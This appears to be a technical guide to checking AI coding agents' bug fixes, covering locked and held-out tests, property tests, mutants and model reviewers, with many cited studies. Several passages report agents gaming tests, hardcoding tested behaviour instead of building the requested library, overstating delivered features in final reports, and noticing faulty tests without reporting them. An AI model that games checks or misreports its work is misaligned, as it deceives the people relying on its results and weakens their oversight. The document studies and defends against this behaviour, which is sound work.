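Some researchers argue against freezing an agent's tests at all. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TDD-Agent*, describe an agent that writes tests first and then the code. After each run it can change the code, the tests or both, for up to ten rounds. The researchers gave it 455 tasks from eight Python projects, each of which involved writing the missing body of a function. They compared it with simpler versions of the same agent:

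| Version | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the code once, without tests | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
| Rereads and revises the code, without tests | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Writes tests first, then revises only the code | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Writes tests first, then revises both | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

Revising both the code and the tests raised scores over frozen tests by 8 points for GPT-5-mini and 11 for DeepSeek. Qwen gained 2 points, or nine tasks, which could be due to chance. The final grades came from the projects' own tests, which the agent could not see or run, so the higher scores reflect better code, not easier tests. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek scored slightly lower with frozen tests than with no tests, probably because some of the frozen tests were wrong and misled the agent.

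This experiment is good evidence against freezing an agent's first draft of its tests. It is weaker evidence against locking tests that someone has checked, because nobody had reviewed the frozen tests and the agent had no way to ask for a correction. The agent that could revise its tests was also prompted, when they passed, to consider whether they were thorough enough, while the agent with frozen tests could not add any. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra tests, which a team can allow without unlocking the old ones.

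The agent usually revised whichever was wrong, the code or the test. Cases where it changed correct code to fit a wrong test, or dropped a valid test to fit wrong code, made up 3% to 8% of each model's failures, or about 20 tasks in all. But most of the failed programs passed the agent's own final tests. Yu and colleagues explain that the tests and the code can become consistent with each other while both miss part of what the function should do.

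An agent should be free to revise the tests it uses while working, but someone else should control the tests used to accept or reject the fix. The TDD-Agent experiment worked this way, since the grading tests stayed fixed.

### How to amend a locked test

1. The agent stops and reports the conflict, leaving the locked test unchanged.
2. Someone other than the fixing agent decides whether the test is wrong, by comparing it with the request and the specification.
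3. That person corrects the test and runs it on the old code.
4. The team records the new version and locks it.
5. The reviewer repeats every earlier verdict that relied on the old version.

**The report.** It should give enough detail for someone to check the claim quickly. For the calendar program, it might read:

```
Problem:     test_february_2000 expects 28 days. The specification says
             to use the Gregorian calendar, in which 2000 is a leap year.
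Tried:       the full leap-year rule. It passes the test for 1900 and
             fails the test for 2000.
Suggestion:  change the expected value for 2000 to 29.
```

Whoever decides what the test should check should not treat the agent's fix as evidence, because the fix may contain the same misunderstanding as the report. *TestJack* applies a similar rule when it audits benchmarks. One agent writes new tests, and a second judges them against the task description, without using the reference fix to work out what the task requires. The second agent rejects any test of behaviour that the description does not request. If the request is unclear, whoever made it should decide, and the team should add the answer to both the request and the test.

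An amended reproducing test should still fail on the old code, and for the right reason. The corrected test for 2000 passes there because the old function already gave the right answer for that year. It is now a pass-to-pass test, and only the test for 1900 shows the reported defect. If the only reproducing test passes on the old code after it is amended, the team no longer has a test that shows the defect.

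**The repeated verdicts.** These are the results for the calendar program before and after the correction:

| Program | Test for 1900 | Old test for 2000 (expects 28) | Corrected test for 2000 (expects 29) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original code | fails | fails | passes |
| The full rule | passes | fails | passes |
| No century year is a leap year | passes | passes | fails |
| A special branch for 1900 | passes | fails | passes |

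Correcting the test reverses the verdict on all three changes. The full rule is now correctly accepted, and the "no century year" rule is correctly rejected. But the branch for 1900 is now wrongly accepted, because the faulty test had been rejecting it by accident. A reviewer who reran only the fix that prompted the report would miss the other two reversals.

Dan and colleagues' revision of SWE-Bench Pro shows how this works on a large scale. Their two audits combined AI agents with human review and flagged 200 tasks. Then 23 engineers spent 404 hours, about two per task, ruling on every complaint. They rejected the complaints about 45 tasks, so even a careful audit can raise many false alarms.

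The engineers could add a missing requirement to the instructions, but they could not rewrite the instructions to match a wrong test. For the `Sample.app` task, they added that the program should remove the ending. If the test was at fault, they generally removed the task from the benchmark. A team fixing a real bug cannot drop the task, so it has to correct the test.

A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, checked an edited instruction by writing a solution from it. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. A team can similarly give the amended request to an agent that has not seen the locked test. If the agent produces a sensible fix that fails, the test may still require something that the request leaves out.

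The researchers also confirmed that the reference fix passed all 642 remaining tasks and that an empty change failed them all. They then ran 11 systems on the revised benchmark. Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the tasks, so few of the remaining tests can be impossible to pass. Its score may be slightly too high, because the researchers used its failures to find faulty tasks in one of the audits.

### Giving the agent a way to stop

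The procedure depends on the agent reporting the conflict instead of gaming the test, and telling it to do so may not be enough. In their main experiment on altered SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues told agents to stop and explain if a test was flawed. But the agents had to keep working for a fixed number of turns, and they received the test failures after each unsuccessful submission.

Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the task immediately by submitting a set phrase asking for human help. On the conflicting tasks, this cut GPT-5's gaming rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. They describe the loss of performance on the original tasks as relatively small. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, but locking the tests should help more with that model.

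*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* tests a more detailed version of the idea. Eight models attempted nine programming contest problems with faulty tests, most of which rejected valid answers. Some agents had a tool for sending a report to a human reviewer. Some had a written policy that prohibited gaming and listed examples. Each row in this table covers 360 runs:

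| What the agent had | Share of runs with gaming |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A short instruction not to game the tests | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The written policy | 9.7% |
| The tool and the policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models never gamed the tests, and the two Gemini models did so 19 times in total. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, gamed the tests slightly more often with either measure alone than with neither. The agents solved about half the problems with or without the two measures, so they didn't appear to be using reports to avoid difficult work.

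Agents often noticed a fault without reporting it. Across all conditions, they mentioned a problem with the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 runs, but in only 213 final answers. A team that wants to hear about faulty tests should therefore explicitly ask agents to report them. In the most successful condition, the instructions also told the agent that reporting a problem would not count as failing the task.

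The experiment does not separate the effect of the tool from the effect of its instructions, which said that reporting was always better than gaming. Nine contest problems are also a narrow sample, and reporting may work differently in a large project where the request is less precise.

The agents sent 154 reports, and 153 of them identified the real fault. This accuracy may not carry over to ordinary work, because every problem on which agents could send a report had a faulty test, so the study did not measure how often an agent would blame a sound one. False reports seem likely, given that engineers rejected the complaints about 45 of the 200 tasks flagged in SWE-Bench Pro. In the experiments on already-repaired bugs, permission to make no change also led some agents to leave faulty code alone. When an agent reports a test, someone should therefore check the test before unlocking it.

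## Checks to add after the test passes

Once a locked test has failed for the right reason and then passed, any further check has to look at behaviour that the test does not cover. These are the main options, roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

| Check | Main cost | Wrong fixes it tends to catch |
|---|---|---|
| Run every existing test | machine time | fixes that break behaviour somebody already tested |
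| Try nearby and boundary inputs | a few minutes of thought | partial fixes and special cases |
| Run held-out tests | writing tests in advance and hiding them from the agent | fixes that fit only the visible test |
| Check general properties | working out exactly when the defect occurs | partial fixes, and damage to inputs nobody thought of |
| Try mutants | many test runs | none directly, but they show which tests are missing |
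| Read the change | a skilled person's attention | special cases, disabled checks and unnecessary edits |

The order of these checks depends on the fix. For example, reading a three-line change takes less time than most other checks, so a reviewer should do it early.

### Run every existing test

A reviewer can run the project's whole test suite with one command. Wang and colleagues found that nearly 8% of the fixes that had passed the benchmark failed another test that the developers had already written. The reviewer should also run the suite on the old code, because a test that failed before the fix isn't evidence against it.

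Someone also has to read the results. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) examined 300 cases in which an agent's work fell short. In at least 43 of them (14.3%), the agent's test output listed by name a test that later failed in grading, and the last result shown for that test was also a failure. The true number is probably higher, because agents often print only a summary.

Existing tests are much worse at finding bugs that nobody anticipated. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) examined 29 real bugs from Python projects. The projects' general tests caught 5 of them, while tests that a model wrote after reading the bug description and the fix caught 20. The model's tests had an advantage because they were written for these specific bugs. The sample also underrepresents the bugs that existing tests catch, since developers usually fix those before anyone reports them.

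### Try nearby and boundary inputs

A reviewer can test the fix with the input from the bug report after changing one thing about it, such as its type, its size or a setting. Yu and colleagues, for their test-strengthening system SWE-ABS, added a test that used a number as Django's database password, and all 25 fixes that didn't convert the password to text failed it.

Empty inputs are also worth testing. Sphinx prints Python expressions in documentation, and one agent's fix removed unnecessary parentheses so that `A[(1, 2)]` became `A[1, 2]`. But it turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python.

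Yu and colleagues sorted 100 of the fixes their new tests had rejected. Type mistakes made up 13% and boundary mistakes 12%. The rest had faulty logic (46%) or repaired only part of the problem (29%), and a nearby input can expose many of those too.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Benchmark Tests Strong Enough?*, examined 66 agents' fixes that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified but failed stronger ones. Their results suggest where to look:

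- In 36 cases, a better choice of input exposed the mistake. One original test in scikit-learn used numbers for which rounding and cutting off the decimals give the same answer.
- In 27 cases, the new test followed a result into other code that used it. One agent changed how a Django function called `escape` writes special characters, but left another function, `urlize`, expecting the old form.
- In 3 cases, the fix worked on a new object and failed on one that the program had already used.

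Boundary inputs are the ones where a rule changes. The leap-year rule changes at multiples of 4, 100 and 400, so 2000 and 2100 are obvious years to test. Random years are far less efficient. If a fix is wrong for w of the 800 years from 1600 to 2399, the number of random draws needed for a 95% chance of hitting one of them is ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − w/800):

| Wrong fix | Years wrong, out of 800 | Random draws needed | One year that exposes it |
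|---|---|---|---|
| Every year up to 1900 has 28 days in February | 76 | 31 | 2100 |
| A special branch for 1900 | 5 | 478 | 2100 |
| No century year is a leap year | 2 | 1,197 | 2000 |

A random year has only a 0.25% chance of exposing the "no century" rule. The 1,197 draws are more than the 800 years in the range, so it would take fewer tests to check every year against Python's own calendar library. Most programs have too many possible inputs for that, and no second program to supply the correct answers.

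Someone has to work out the expected answer for each new input. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) ran model-written tests on faulty Python functions and concluded that the tests do not reliably catch faults unless people check the expected results. The study kept only the faults hardest to catch, so the tests would probably do better on ordinary mistakes.

### Keep some tests back

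For the leap-year repair, the reviewer could show the agent the test for 1900 and hold out the tests for 2000 and 2100. The agent can't special-case an input it doesn't know about, except by luck.

Held-out tests are most useful if they are of a different kind from the visible ones. *SpecBench* (2026) has 30 large programming tasks, from data parsers to operating system kernels. In its database task, the visible tests check single features, such as selecting rows or joining two tables, while the held-out tests combine several features in one query. Agents' pass rates were lower on the held-out tests, and the gap grew with task complexity.

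*SpecBench* calls this difference the "reward hacking gap", but a fix can fail a held-out test even when the agent hasn't gamed the visible tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026) makes this point and looks for more specific evidence, such as values copied from the visible tests into the program.

#### What happens when the agent gets the results

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) ran a controlled experiment at Microsoft with 222 hidden tests. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, using either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild a data table from one web framework in another. They specified a reusable library, meaning code that other programs could build on.

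The tests operated the table in a web browser, so they needed a demonstration page that used the library. In 6 of the 18 runs the agents had no access to the tests. In the other 12 they could run the tests and see which ones failed by name, but could not read them. The researchers then checked whether four functions of the table, such as sorting and column resizing, really ran from the library:

| Access to the tests | Runs | Tests passed, out of 222 | Runs where the page bypassed the library for at least one function |
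|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 148 to 189 | 0 |
| Available, and the agent ran them | 11 | 221 or 222 | 7 |
| Available, but the agent never ran them | 1 | 161 | 0 |

In the seven runs, the agent wrote the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration page, and the library's version was unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run scored 221 with a single 1,758-line file and no library, yet the agent's final report listed sorting, selection and resizing as delivered.

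To confirm the result, Ma and colleagues replaced library functions with ones that did nothing and ran the tests again. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resizing tests still passed, so the library could not have been doing the resizing. In a Claude run that had used the library properly, 12 of the 29 failed. A reviewer can check a fix the same way, by disabling a piece of the new code and seeing whether any test fails.

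The researchers do not call this cheating, because the tests were fair and a proper library could pass them all. Access to the results also helped, as four of the Claude runs passed all 222 tests with a working library and no run without the tests came close. The experiment covered only one task and two models, and the task involved building something new, so its rates are weak evidence about repairs. But it does show that an agent can get a nearly perfect score without building what was requested, even when it cannot read the tests.

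Simple retrying also makes held-out tests less informative. Take 100 bugs, and suppose that the agent repairs 60 of them correctly at the first attempt and cannot repair the other 40. Each wrong fix has a 20% chance of passing the held-out tests. If the agent learns that it has failed and submits a new fix, it gets another chance to pass by luck:

| Attempts allowed | Bugs with a wrong fix that passes | Chance that a passing fix is correct |
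|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 88% |
| 3 | 20 | 75% |
| 5 | 27 | 69% |
| 10 | 36 | 63% |

These figures are made up. Real agents can use feedback to repair some of the 40, but they can also use it to tailor their code to the tests, which would make the last column worse. If the agent learns that the test for 2100 failed, it might find the full rule or just add a branch for 2100.

It is best to run the held-out tests once, at the end. If the fix fails one, the reviewer can explain which requirement it violates, add the failed test to the visible locked tests, and write a new held-out test for the next attempt.

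### Check general properties

A property is a statement that should be true for a whole class of inputs. Kiro's *The bug fix paradox*, from the makers of an Amazon coding tool, describes a useful way to apply properties to repairs. It begins with the "bug condition", which says exactly when the defect occurs. A correct fix should then have two properties:

- **Fix:** whenever the bug condition holds, the program now does what it should.
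- **Preservation:** whenever it does not hold, the program does the same as before.

The old leap-year function is wrong when 100 divides the year and 400 does not. With a copy of the old function under the name `old_days_in_february`, one test can check both properties:

```python
def bug_condition(year):
    return year % 100 == 0 and year % 400 != 0

def test_february_properties():
    for year in range(1600, 2400):
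        if bug_condition(year):
            assert days_in_february(year) == 28
        else:
            assert days_in_february(year) == old_days_in_february(year)
```

Together, the two properties catch every wrong version of the function:

| Change | The 6 faulty years are now right | The other 794 years are unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The full rule | yes | yes |
| No century year is a leap year | yes | no, 1600 and 2000 change |
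| A special branch for 1900 | no, five are still wrong | yes |
| Every year up to 1900 has 28 days | no, three are still wrong | no, 73 change |

The preservation property is particularly useful for the effort it takes to check, because the old program supplies the expected answers. But it also requires the new program to keep any other bugs in the old one, so a fix that happens to correct one of them will fail.

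This check depends on a correct bug condition. If somebody leaves out the 400-year rule, the correct fix fails the test and the "no century" rule passes. Writing the condition is about as hard as writing the fix in this small example, but it can be easier in larger programs. Kiro's main example is a program that stores values in a branching structure called a tree and crashes when it deletes certain ones. The condition describes the shape of the trees that cause the crash. The fix property requires the program to delete the value and keep the rest in order, so an agent cannot satisfy it by suppressing the error.

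Kiro checks these properties with Hypothesis, a Python library that generates hundreds of test inputs. The generator needs to produce enough inputs that meet the bug condition, and fewer than one in a hundred random years meets it. According to Kiro's article, performance problems and timing errors are hard to express as properties. The article gives worked examples but no measured success rate.

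*Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases* (Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2025) compared model-written property tests with ordinary tests that use fixed examples. Each kind found 68.75% of the bugs, and the two together found 81.25%. These results suggest using both kinds, though the sample may have been small, since the percentages would fit 11 and 13 bugs out of 16.

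In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (2026), an agent wrote tests for properties taken mostly from the documentation of ten programs, including compilers and databases. The tests revealed 65 new bugs that maintainers confirmed. Most of the reported bugs produced wrong results, which a tool that only watches for crashes would miss. Some documented properties were hard to test because the program's output did not show the behaviour they described.

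### Use mutants to find missing tests

A mutant is a copy of a program with one small deliberate error. If all the tests pass on a mutant, they would not notice that error in a real fix. Here is the full leap-year rule:

```python
def days_in_february(year):
    if year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0):
        return 29
    return 28
```

Suppose the project has tests for 1900, 2023 and 2024. Four mutants give these results:

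| Mutant | Years it gets wrong | Existing tests | A test that would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove everything in the inner brackets | the six faulty years | one fails | 1900 |
| Remove `or year % 400 == 0` | 1600 and 2000 | all pass | 2000 |
| Change 400 to 200 | 1800 and 2200 | all pass | 1800 |
| Change 400 to 16 | none | all pass | none |

Removing the 400-year rule produces the "no century" rule, and the survival of this mutant shows that the project needs a test for 2000. The mutant that replaces 400 with 200 would pass tests for both 2000 and 2100. The mutant that replaces 400 with 16 is equivalent to the original, since a century year is divisible by 16 exactly when it is divisible by 400. No test can catch an equivalent mutant, so reviewing one wastes time.

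Mutants are much less helpful if the program is already wrong. If the agent submitted the "no century" rule and the reviewer made mutants of it, removing the century condition or changing 100 to 200 would make the test for 1900 fail. The tests would look strong, but no mutant would lead the reviewer to check the year 2000, because a missing rule can't be altered.

#### SWE-ABS

SWE-ABS and STING, Li and colleagues' system, avoid this problem by starting from the reference fix. SWE-ABS uses GPT-5 and works in two stages:

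1. The model reads the issue, the reference fix and its tests, and writes more tests, including unusual cases.
2. It reviews these tests for details that the issue does not require, such as the exact words of an error message, and makes them less strict.
3. A program finds the code that affects the changed lines or depends on them. The model then writes tests for any of that code that the tests do not yet run.
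4. In the second stage, the model writes wrong versions of the reference fix that still pass the original tests.
5. Three model judgements decide by majority whether each version is relevant to the issue and whether it really behaves differently.
6. If a wrong version passes the new tests, the model adds a test to reject it. If an equivalent version fails, the model relaxes the test responsible.

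The last step guards against both kinds of error, but it did not remove every over-strict test, so the researchers had to correct 53 tasks by hand. In one task, the reference fix shortened a printed value to 42 characters, and a new test required every fix to do the same.

Most of the improvement came from the tests written in the first step, which exposed wrong fixes in 190 tasks. Covering more code raised this to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. A team that wants stronger tests can therefore start by asking a model for more cases and checking the expected answers, and save mutants for code where mistakes have serious consequences. The whole process cost about $2.50 per task.

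#### STING

STING uses GPT-5-mini and relies more heavily on mutants:

1. It makes small mechanical changes to the reference fix, using 32 rules such as replacing "equal" with "not equal". The model also writes ten wrong versions for each task.
2. It removes duplicates, cosmetic changes and versions that a model judges equivalent.
3. It runs the existing tests on the rest and keeps the versions that pass.
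4. The model compares each of these with the reference fix and writes tests to tell them apart, using only the program's public functions.
5. STING keeps a test only if it passes on the reference fix and fails on at least one wrong version.
6. It rewrites the reference fix without changing its behaviour, for example by renaming variables, and discards any test that fails on the rewritten code. A model also looks for tests that depend on details of the reference fix.

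The last step removed 23% of the candidate tests and left 1,014. Wrong versions passed the original tests in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%). That share may be slightly too high, because any equivalent version the filter missed would count as a wrong version that passed. The model's versions were much harder to catch than the mechanical ones, which passed in only 50 tasks.

Li and colleagues also examined why the original tests had missed the wrong versions in 77 of the tasks. In 56% of these tasks, the tests used too few inputs. In 19% they skipped part of the changed code, in 17% their assertions were too weak, and in 8% they ignored surrounding conditions, such as an existing system setting.

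#### How far scores fell

| | SWE-ABS | STING |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with stronger tests | 251 of 500 | 211 of 500 |
| Agents rechecked | 30 | 10 |
| Passing fixes rejected | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) | 329 of about 3,850 (8.5%) |
| Fall in agents' scores | 14.6 points on average | 4.2 to 9.0 points |

Both systems rechecked the agent that scored 78.8% on the original tests, and SWE-ABS rejected 83 of its fixes while STING rejected 32, so the choice of agents does not explain the difference. SWE-ABS used a stronger model and may have found more real mistakes, but it may also have rejected more correct fixes. Without the 53 tasks that needed correcting, SWE-ABS still rejected 1,683 fixes, or 15.2%. Li and colleagues checked 66 of STING's rejections by hand and found at most one doubtful case, so STING's rate of 8.5% is close to a minimum for these agents.

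A harder benchmark does not necessarily have better tests. SWE-ABS exposed wrong fixes in 97 of 150 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, and scores fell by 16.5 points on average.

Neither system can run on a new bug, because a new bug has no reference fix. A team can still use part of the idea by asking a person or a model to list plausible wrong fixes from the bug report alone. For the leap-year report, the list would probably include "no century year is a leap year", which a test for the year 2000 would catch.

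### Write tests for the fix you have

SWE-ABS and STING write their tests without looking at what a particular agent did, but *TestJack* starts from the agent's fix. Its auditing agent lists the requirements in the task description, then searches the change for code that the tests never run, signs of gaming and ordinary mistakes. For each suspected mistake, it writes a test that must fail on the agent's fix and pass on the reference fix. A second agent then checks each test against the task description.

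The audit covered 4,487 passing fixes by models from 2026, and found a violated requirement in 1,545 of them (34.4%):

| Benchmark | Passing fixes | Shown to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The total depends heavily on DeepSWE, whose tasks are long and involve new features as well as repairs. An agent has more chances to miss a requirement when there are many. The figure for SWE-bench Verified is probably a better guide to small repairs, though it comes from a single model, GPT-5.6-sol.

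Reading the fix before writing tests helped catch many more wrong fixes. On three of the benchmarks, tests that *TestJack* wrote from the task alone caught only 13.4% of the fixes that the full audit had rejected, and SWE-ABS caught 9.9%. This comparison favours *TestJack* because its own audit determines which fixes count as wrong. Still, reading the fix helps because an unusual branch in the code can suggest a test input that nobody could have predicted beforehand.

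*TestJack* also tried a cheaper method, which audits a few fixes for each task and runs the resulting tests on all the others. This method found 72.4% of the wrong fixes that the full audit found, at 15.4% of the cost. However, the full audit had accepted about half of the fixes that the cheaper method rejected, often because the task description was unclear. A team that reuses a test from one attempt on another should therefore check each failure before rejecting the fix.

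### Read the change

Maintainers mention some requirements only in code review, so no test covers them. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 303 repair tasks built around such requirements from real reviews. In one task, a program should raise an error for an unsupported data type, and the message should name the type. An ordinary test checks for the error, and a separate test checks the message.

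Four models produced 644 fixes that passed the ordinary tests, and 221 of these (34.3%) broke the review requirement, even though the agents' instructions stated it. GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, at 29.5%. When He and colleagues left the requirement out of the instructions, about half of the passing fixes broke it. Stating a requirement helps, but someone still has to check that the fix meets it. The requirement also made the repair harder. GPT-5.4-mini passed the ordinary tests in 71.6% of tasks without it and 61.7% with it.

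These rates are probably higher than in everyday work, because the researchers chose tasks where a natural fix would break the requirement. The pattern of mistakes is more useful. The agents did relatively badly when a fix had to cover more than the reported case, or when the program had to release files or other resources after use. A reviewer can look for both while reading the change, along with these signs:

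| Sign in the change | What to find out |
|---|---|
| A value that appears in the test but not in the request | whether any rule justifies it |
| A check that the agent removed or made conditional | which inputs the program should still reject |
| A handler that catches every kind of error | which other errors it now hides |
| No change to the code that produced the wrong value | what else uses that value |
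| A different form of output from an existing function | whether other code expects the old form |
| The same mistake still present in similar code | whether those cases fail too |
| An edit that the request does not seem to need | what it is for |
| New code that nothing else appears to use | whether the tests fail without it |

Any of these signs can appear in a correct fix, but the reviewer can often find out whether there is a problem with a single test. For example, if the fix has a branch for 1900, the reviewer can try 1800 or 2100. According to Kiro's article, agents are nearly twice as likely as people to add defensive checks, so a reviewer will see many harmless ones.

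#### Language models as reviewers

A second model can read every change cheaply, but it misses many wrong fixes. In *More Effort or a Different Model?*, Claude Opus caught 20 of 50 wrong fixes at medium effort and 19 at high effort. The 50 exclude five other fixes that only a close reading had shown to be wrong.

Sometimes the reviewing model found the defect and accepted the fix anyway. At high effort, Claude Haiku accepted 28 wrong fixes, and its reviews of 16 of them described what was wrong. A person who read only the verdicts would have missed those defects, so it is better to ask the model for a list of possible defects and have someone decide which ones matter.

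The models also raised false alarms: 27 of their 232 rejections were of correct fixes. Most of these 27 reviews still described a real defect. In 18, the official fix shares the defect, and in 5, the defect was outside the scope of the issue. Only one review described a defect that definitely did not occur.

Comparing a change with what an honest solution would have looked like seems to help reviewers detect gaming. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that models often made this comparison when they reviewed code successfully. Many of the reviews that missed gaming described the solution as merely poor engineering.

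False alarms make up a larger share of all alarms when most fixes are correct. In the earlier example, 60 correct fixes and 8 wrong ones pass the test. Suppose a reviewing model catches 40% of the wrong fixes and rejects 5% of the correct ones (the 5% is invented). The model would reject about three of each, so half of its alarms would be false. The share of correct fixes would rise from 88% among those that pass the test to 92% among those the model also accepts. A reviewer can recover most of the falsely rejected fixes by asking the model for a test that shows the defect, then checking that the test's expected answer is right.
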